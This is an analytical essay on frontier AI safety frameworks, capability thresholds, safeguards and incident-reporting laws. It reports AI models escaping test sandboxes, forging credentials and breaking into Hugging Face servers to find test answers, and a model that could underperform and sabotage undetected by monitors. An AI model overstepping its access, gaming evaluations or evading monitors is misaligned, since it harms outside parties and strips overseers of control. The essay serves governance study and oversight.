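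The policy did create one duty, which requires an explanation but no safeguard. When Anthropic releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Another forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that the company missed the deadline for Mythos.

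Anthropic has continued to act on cyber risk without a threshold. In October, when it launched a wider programme to protect critical infrastructure and open-source software, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet been reduced enough. On 30 November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was postponing its newest model to develop stronger protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

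A threshold would have made these decisions more predictable. Nobody could have predicted from Anthropic's policy that it would withhold Mythos Preview, and outsiders cannot check what "satisfied" will mean in January. Anthropic could also release the model early under pressure from competitors without breaking any published cyber rule.

A threshold might not have made Anthropic more cautious. OpenAI's High level allows a company to release a model to the public once its safeguards are sufficient. If Anthropic had used the same rule, it might have concluded that its filters were good enough and released Mythos Preview in April.

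### Who decides, and on what evidence

The Forum says that thresholds set "clear boundaries" in advance, and that decisions might become more ad hoc without them. In practice, applying a threshold still requires judgment, because the company chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and interprets the results.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership, which decides. At Google DeepMind, the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, supports the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

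The choice of test can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates the GPT-5.6 models High rather than Critical for cybersecurity, because the strongest of them could find flaws and build parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets on their own. That rating depends on which targets count as hardened, so an independent tester with easier targets might have rated the models Critical. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating later that year.

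AISI's simulations cannot settle the question either, because The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but is unsure about well-defended ones. Finishing The Last Ones is therefore strong evidence of skill, but not proof that a model can defeat the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition. AISI is building tests with active defences, which would be much more useful for judging both of OpenAI's levels.

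The result also depends on how much computation testers let a model use while it works. AISI measures this in tokens and normally limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens each, so that it can compare models over time. With this limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without it, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. A company that tested only with the limit could report that the model could not reliably solve the sixth task, even though an attacker who let it use more tokens would find that it could.

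AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. No company's cyber threshold specifies a budget. The compute thresholds in law do not fill this gap, because they count the operations used to train a model, not to run it. Two attackers could use the same model, and only the one who can afford more tokens might succeed.

Anthropic's early policy gave testers some numbers, such as 1% of compute for drawing out a model's abilities and a sixfold safety buffer. The company dropped these in October 2024, along with its fixed tests, and asked testers instead to match the effort it would expect from real attackers. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic's judgement of how hard an attacker would try.

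A verdict can also go out of date without a new model. Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between two checkpoints with the same name. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

Google DeepMind tries to deal with this by setting "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, so that it has a warning before a model reaches one. It also checks later versions of a model for meaningful new abilities. When a model sets off an alert, the company may decide that the model is still far from the critical level and raise the alert threshold. This can be a sensible correction to a test that was too easy, but it also means that the company can change its own warning threshold after a model has reached it.

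Compute thresholds are the closest to objective, since two people who count the operations in the same training run should get nearly the same answer. But they are also the least informative about how dangerous a model is.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it said that its capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it clear evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but when its models approached the thresholds, it could not tell whether they had crossed them.

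Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This uncertainty gave Anthropic only a weak case for asking others to add safeguards.

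This explains why thresholds failed to create a consensus, but it does not fully explain the rewrite. Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 despite the ambiguity. Other reasons mattered more in its decision to drop its commitment to pause. It believed that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It also thought that one company could not achieve some of the protections it might need at higher levels. It cited research from RAND, a policy institute, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

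In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A footnote in the policy let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent protections. The commitment to pause was therefore less firm than many readers believed, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

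The rewrite changed several thresholds as well as the commitment. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. For such a model, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It also made security against theft by state-level attackers a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a threshold for models that could sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors.

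Williams and Freund were rather negative about the update at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it closely. They concluded that it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments Anthropic would not follow, and they valued the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. But they worried that other companies would treat the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent.

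Their argument about incentives is convincing, but it supports more than one remedy. Anthropic reduced the temptation to misjudge its models by easing the burdens that follow from a high verdict. It could instead have kept those burdens and let someone else make the judgment. In Version 3.4, Anthropic comes close to accepting this point, saying that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

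For now, outside review has a limited role. When Williams and Freund wrote, the policy required it only if a model was "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic had significantly redacted the Risk Report. In April, version 3.2 of the policy gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. This partly answers the criticism, although the trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

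The rewritten threshold for AI research has also been hard to apply. Since July, one way to meet it has been for AI to progress at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The company must also find it plausible that automation caused much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, computation and efficiency would each normally triple in a year, making models nine times better by its measure. Doubling that rate of progress would make them 81 times better in a year, because two years of ninefold gains would fit into one.

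This threshold depends on events outside the model. If AI tools doubled the speed of research while a shortage of chips halved it, overall progress would stay the same and the model would not meet this part of the test. If the shortage ended, the model could cross the threshold without any change in its abilities. Anthropic chose this deliberately because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not just a large contribution from AI. It has a separate test for models that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

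Williams and Freund also hoped that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, would show whether the company was making progress. Some early evidence suggests that it does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met one goal almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The goal was to match or beat the combined results of outside participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and the system was not designed to test its defences against cyberattacks.

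## Mitigation: which safeguards count and how much is enough

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer usually promises to mitigate the risk. But companies can disagree about which measures count, whether to rate the model before or after applying them, and how well they must work. Much depends on these choices. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time and released it to the public two days later.

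### What counts as a safeguard

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check its answers. The developer can also limit risky abilities to users whose identity and work it has verified, protect the weights from theft, monitor the model for actions it wasn't permitted to take, or stop developing the model.

These measures deal with different dangers. Filters are useless against a thief who has copied the weights, because the thief can run the model without them, and good security does not stop a paying customer from asking for help with a cyberattack. Where a company applies its safeguards also matters. In the Hugging Face incident, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a hacking test. After later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so,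 OpenAI already had safeguards that would have worked but was not using them during the hacking test.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "safeguard" very broadly. Its safeguard guidelines for Critical biological models include contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, which might save lives but would not change what the model does. OpenAI may also argue that a model will not cause harm by itself because it cannot act autonomously, which is a fact about the model rather than a measure anyone has taken. The same list of guidelines includes halting development.

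Companies' descriptions of their security are especially hard to compare. In its first framework, Meta (2025) allowed only a core research team to access a model rated High, and only a small number of experts to access one rated Critical. Meta also promised to protect a Critical model from theft, but only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A company could keep that promise without strong security if it found strong security too expensive.

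OpenAI requires security controls that meet a "High standard" for High models, and describes that standard through general principles, such as giving employees only the access they need. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, objects that nobody can judge a company's security from principles like these. It asks OpenAI to name the attackers it plans to withstand, as Anthropic does, and to publish the results of simulated attacks. It also recommends that OpenAI prepare for the top level of RAND's five-level security scale, which means withstanding the most capable states.

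Naming the attacker would be a big improvement, because testers could then imitate that attacker. OpenAI has outside audits and certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard. These mainly show that a company has suitable controls and follows them, not that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal the model weights.

### Scoring before and after safeguards

In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to score each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. The score without safeguards determined how well the company had to protect the model's weights, which makes sense because someone who stole them could remove the safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was High or below.

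Suppose a model could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended networks, and therefore scored Critical without safeguards. If refusal training and filters brought the score down to Medium, OpenAI could release the model. If they brought it down only to High, OpenAI could keep improving the model but not release it. If the score stayed at Critical, OpenAI could only do work that made the model safer.

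The score with safeguards was the weak part of this system. OpenAI planned to get it by rerunning the same evaluations on the protected model. The commentary on version 2 calls this "totally inadequate", because safeguards usually work when a tester asks a dangerous question directly but may fail when someone tries to get around them. OpenAI was aware of the problem, since it had told its testers to look for the worst known case. A high average refusal rate can hide a serious weakness. If a model refused 98% of dangerous requests and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

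In April 2025, OpenAI stopped scoring models with their safeguards in place. The High and Critical levels now describe what a model could do without safeguards, and the company assesses the safeguards in a separate Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains.

This is a better way to think about safeguards, but it makes ratings from before and after the change hard to compare. OpenAI might have announced a well-protected model as Medium in 2024 but would have to call the same model High or Critical today, even though the danger to the public is the same.

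### How much is enough

In April 2026, Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also has its own wording for when safeguards are good enough. The table compares it with the other main standards.

| Document | What the company must establish | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | It has adequately mitigated severe risks | Each company |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
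| OpenAI's governance framework | The remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with "appropriate safety margins" | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A Risk Report explains whether the model's benefits justify its risks | Anthropic, sometimes with approval from its board and trust |
| Meta's 2026 framework | Safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated" | Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk |

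None of these standards includes a number. Anthropic's standard takes a model's benefits into account, so it could allow a risk that OpenAI's would not if the model were useful enough. OpenAI's phrase is a little odd, since minimizing a risk means making it as small as possible, while "sufficiently" implies that a larger risk could be acceptable.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. The critical commentary called the standard "super vague" and said that OpenAI does not specify a level of assurance, or how confident it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI also uses the same wording for High and Critical models, so the standard does not indicate how much stronger a Critical model's safeguards should be.

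OpenAI requires its staff to choose, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold" it must reach. For example, they might require a filter to catch 99% of requests for a working cyberweapon. But OpenAI does not commit to publishing these thresholds, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether a safeguard passed easily, barely passed or had an easy test.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. This is nearly correct as a reading of the text, because OpenAI describes its list of safeguards as illustrative and warns readers not to treat it as a "definitive checklist". OpenAI may still use safeguards from the list, and it applied many of them to Astra. But it chose them itself, and it could choose differently next time without breaking its policy.

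The European approach adds a formal decision about whether to accept the risk that remains. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework, drawn mainly from the EU Code of Practice, that makes risk acceptance a separate step. OpenAI included a similar step in the governance framework it wrote to comply with the Code. OpenAI must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is useful because it gives the company a reason to reopen the decision later.

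However, the only safety margin OpenAI describes there is its precautionary approach to capability thresholds. A margin for safeguards could instead require, for example, that a filter hold for 300 hours if OpenAI expected most attackers to give up trying to get past it after 100.

### A lower bar for Critical

When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it also made the Critical level for cybersecurity easier to reach. Under the 2023 wording, a model qualified if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across "all software projects" without human help. OpenAI replaced that phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems". It did not change the other route to Critical, through novel attacks on hardened targets.

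The change may have decided Astra's rating. OpenAI's experts had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and were not allowed to give it any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

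These results are strong evidence that Astra can defeat hardened systems, but they do not show that it can exploit all software. They fit the 2023 definition of High at least as well, since that level covered valuable exploits against hardened targets. Astra might therefore have been rated only High under the original wording.

OpenAI could perhaps have argued for a lower rating even under the new wording. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although it found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts' results and made the cautious decision to choose Critical.

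### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI said that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused.

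OpenAI has a reasonable defence under its own wording. On 7 August it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. The duty to halt also ends once the company has "specified" the safeguards, even if it has not finished installing them. A separate rule requires safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk during development, and pausing the activities that did not meet this requirement was a sensible way to follow it.

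OpenAI does not seem to have published a Critical standard. Version 2 of its framework describes only the High one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical before that update. Outsiders can read a description of the new controls but have nothing to compare them with.

The Critical level did not cause all of the delay. After the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, because of both the incident and the concerns about Astra, and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical and announced that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release.

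Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. The public version restricted cybersecurity work, while a small group of testers got access to more advanced abilities. OpenAI planned to extend this access to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

When OpenAI asked Astra to write code demonstrating that a software flaw was exploitable, the public version, with its standard safeguards, completed 2.4% of the tasks, while the version with Daybreak Blue access completed 92%. As long as the public version's safeguards hold, most of the danger behind Astra's rating is therefore limited to a version that few people can use.

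### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI considered two main ways Astra could cause severe harm: a malicious user could misuse it, or the model could attack something on its own initiative. The evidence about misuse is fairly encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran this test without the filters it uses in its products, so the complete system should do better. But OpenAI designed the requests to defeat earlier models, which probably makes Astra's improvement look larger than it is.

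Four private companies also tried to defeat the safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of protection had blocked them, but none found a method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had even more access, found new ways to get the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these methods and kept testing. The companies' failure therefore shows only that the safeguards are hard to defeat, and OpenAI acknowledges that any such model probably has some weaknesses of this kind.

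To test whether Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but on 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

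OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can stop the model when it seems to be doing something unauthorized. But the company found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI treats monitoring as a second layer of protection and relies mainly on the model being well behaved. So if training failed in a way the tests did not reveal, the backup is weaker than it was for the previous model.

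Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's final judgement. The full Safeguards Report is private, partly because it contains information that could help attackers. The summary in the system card names disasters OpenAI wants to prevent, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system, but it does not estimate how likely they are with the safeguards in place or state what likelihood would have been too high.

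In 2023, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations and mitigations. Version 2 instead calls for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testing is available. A tester can report that a filter withstood a week of attacks, but an auditor could read the private report and judge whether its conclusion follows from the evidence.

### Meta's stop rule

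Under Meta's first framework, a model reached the Critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the setting where it planned to deploy the model. The framework labelled this level "Stop development" and the High level "Do not release", which makes it seem much stricter than OpenAI's. But the stop rule did not apply if Meta's safeguards worked.

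Meta therefore used "Critical" for a model whose danger it could not control with safeguards, while OpenAI used it for a model that still needed safeguards.

Meta's new framework is closer to OpenAI's. The company now assigns a level before it applies safeguards and uses that level to choose security measures. It then judges the remaining risk separately before release. It has also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", so a model could count even if a rival's model offered similar help.

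In 2025, Meta clearly promised to "stop development" of models that reach the critical threshold and that it cannot mitigate. The main text no longer contains that promise and now says that Meta will "implement the measures outlined in Table 1" for such models. This does not prove that Meta has abandoned the stop rule, since the table could include one. The introduction also still makes development conditional on safeguards, at least for models that would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario.

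Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework and called it "significantly updated and more rigorous". That is a fair description of the rating, because the new threshold should apply to more models. This wider scope is also a good reason to soften an automatic stop. If Meta rates models before adding safeguards, some will reach the top level even though ordinary safeguards can make them safe.

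The table applies the different rules to a model with Astra's abilities.

| Framework | Likely rating | What the company needs for release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | High or Critical without safeguards | A score of Medium or below with safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical | A decision by OpenAI's leadership that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Meta, 2025 | Critical only if safeguards fail | Safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate |
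| Meta, 2026 | Probably critical before safeguards | A decision by a senior executive that the remaining risk is acceptable |

All four allow the company to release such a model if its safeguards are good enough. The older versions set a fixed level that the protected model had to reach, while the newer ones leave more to the judgement of the people in charge.

### Did Critical lose its force?

Supporters of OpenAI's approach can argue that the Critical level served its purpose. On the day OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended its monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of the model with tools. It also strengthened the protection of the weights and required workloads to meet stricter rules or stop. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers. Some of this would have happened anyway after the Hugging Face incident,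 but the rules specific to Astra are hard to explain without the rating.

Critics can argue that OpenAI's Critical level used to require halting development and now allows a model to be released with care. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 rewrite, interprets the old level as "critical capability, do not train further", with deletion of the model as a last resort. By that standard, releasing Astra within a month was a major retreat.

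This interpretation is stricter than what OpenAI wrote in 2023. The original framework allowed the company to develop and even release a model that would be rated Critical without safeguards, as long as the version with safeguards scored low enough. Those rules might not have blocked Astra's release, because OpenAI could have used the model's 2.4% completion rate to argue that the public version was no worse than Medium, a level that allowed a model to double the productivity of people carrying out cyberattacks.

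OpenAI has weakened its conditions for release, as critics say, but it did so in April 2025, well before Astra. It replaced a fixed score with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, and dropped its promise of independent audits. The old score was not a very good test of safeguards, so replacing it was reasonable. Dropping the audits is harder to justify, because outsiders have more reason to want independent checks when a company relies more on its own judgement.

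The softer rule may have the advantage of giving developers less incentive to underrate their models, a problem GovAI saw in Anthropic's old commitment to pause. OpenAI had less reason to avoid the Critical label because it could still release Astra after adding safeguards. This may help explain why it chose the higher rating when it could have used Irregular's results to argue for the lower one.

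But even with an accurate label, the public does not know what would have kept Astra off the market. For its next Critical model, OpenAI could make this clear without bringing back an automatic stop. Before testing begins, it could publish how long the safeguards must withstand skilled attackers and how often the monitors must catch a misbehaving model. It could then let an auditor with access to the private report confirm the results.

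## Incident: what must be reported, to whom and how soon

When safeguards fail, a developer may have to tell a government what happened. California, New York and Illinois require reports of a "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tracks "AI incidents" but cannot make anyone report them. These definitions differ mainly in whether an event must harm someone to count.

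### The American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
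- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only one of these that can count as an incident when nobody is harmed, and it does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The rules on model weights and loss of control set no minimum number of casualties, so a single injury, such as a broken arm, would be enough.

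A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The injury condition can delay a report by months. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March, and in September someone uses the copy in an attack that injures hospital patients. The developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it learned of the injuries, six months after the state could have started to prepare.

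SB 53's whistleblower provisions define an incident more broadly, so a theft of weights also counts if it results in property damage. This definition mainly determines which employees the law protects, namely those whose job includes managing the risk of such incidents, and does not add to what companies must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies do not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger that has not yet become an incident. However, large developers regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so it might learn of some dangers that way.

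New York and Illinois copied California's four kinds of incident but shortened the deadline to 72 hours. In Illinois, the clock starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time by delaying a formal determination. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, counts the 72 hours from either that point or a formal determination, and does not specify which applies if they differ. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini, the same day as New York's.

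New York first proposed a much broader rule. An early Senate print of the RAISE bill, S. 6953-A, used the term "safety incident" to cover a model acting on its own without a user's request, theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The event did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The 2026 amendment replaced the term with California's.

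### The European and OECD definitions

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

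The EU Code of Practice sets firmer deadlines for companies that sign it, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The breach category explicitly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, which the Act's definition does not mention. Companies can send a short first report and add details later.

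The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A delivery robot hitting a pedestrian is an incident, while one swerving into a crowded pavement without hitting anyone is a hazard.

| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
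| California, SB 53 | Yes, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
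| Illinois | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report |
| New York, early RAISE bill | No, but there must be evidence of increased risk | 72 hours | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
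| EU Code of Practice | Yes, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| OECD | Yes for an incident, no for a hazard | None | Nobody |

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a developer finds that a model in testing can reach the internet when it should not. Warning other developers about the flaw is information sharing, which is usually voluntary and ongoing. If the model then harms someone, formally notifying a government is incident reporting, while cutting off the model's access and repairing the damage are incident response.

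The Forum argues that rules that merge these activities can become too broad or too narrow. If companies had to report everything worth sharing, officials would receive every false alarm and might overlook the serious cases. Companies might also stop warning each other if a warning could trigger a legal duty. But if companies shared only what they had to report, a definition like California's would often leave them with nothing to share until someone was hurt. The Forum adds that requiring reports does not give an agency the staff or skills to act on them.

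OpenAI already makes a similar distinction in its governance framework. It uses broad internal definitions to decide which events to investigate, then checks each event against the reporting rules in every relevant law. This is sensible, because engineers should not have to interpret three statutes before shutting down a misbehaving model. It also means a company can truthfully say it had no reportable incidents in a year when it investigated dozens of events.

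The distinction is useful, but the Forum's members are companies that would have to file the reports, and some of its recommendations suit them. For example, it says voluntary sharing is generally better for near misses. Its sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, so far includes only six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no figures. A government could accept the Forum's three categories and still require companies to report near misses, perhaps with a simpler form and a longer deadline.

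The Forum also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set as though a company has already found the root cause. This is a weak objection to the state laws, because Illinois asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and all three states let developers amend their reports.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case for testing these definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models escaped their isolated test environments, communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and limited private data. No human told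 them to attack the company, and no injuries were reported.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and announced its involvement on 21 July. If a reporting duty began on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July under a 72-hour rule, 25 July under the Code's five-day rule and 4 August under California's rule. OpenAI's public announcement came before all three deadlines, although an announcement is not a formal report.

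It is less clear whether California required a report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that it did not, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both reasons are overstated. The law's deception rule does not require harm, and its exclusion covers only evaluations designed to get a model to deceive its developer, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software.

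A regulator could therefore argue that the deception rule applied. The models forged administrator credentials on OpenAI's own systems, which arguably evaded its controls by deception. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI could reply that exploiting a security flaw is not the same as deceiving someone, or that a limited intrusion did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. I think the second reply is weaker, given how far the models got without human direction, but neither is unreasonable. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED. The public cannot check whether this included a report under SB 53, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

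The answer would have been clearer, and perhaps earlier, under New York's original rule in the early RAISE bill. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the May events were. Under the early bill, a regulator could have treated those events as a critical failure of controls if they were evidence of increased risk of critical harm. A report made at the time would have reached officials about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

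Experts disagree about the EU's reporting rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that OpenAI may not have had to report it. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

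The wording allows both views. The Act's duties apply to models that a company offers in the EU, but the model mainly responsible for the break-in was for internal use only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, was also involved. If only the internal model had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker, even with the same damage. The Code supports reporting more clearly, because it names cyberattacks.

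Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the EU AI Office asked both companies for more information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Anthropic's case involved models that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv separately reported that OpenAI had not filed a formal report about another security incident, "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

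### A near miss and a theft

Two other events test the limits of the definitions. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes a real near miss. A misconfigured test led a Meta model to attempt a cyberattack on another company's system, but the attempt did no damage. In the second event, which is hypothetical, thieves have copied the weights of a frontier model, but nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

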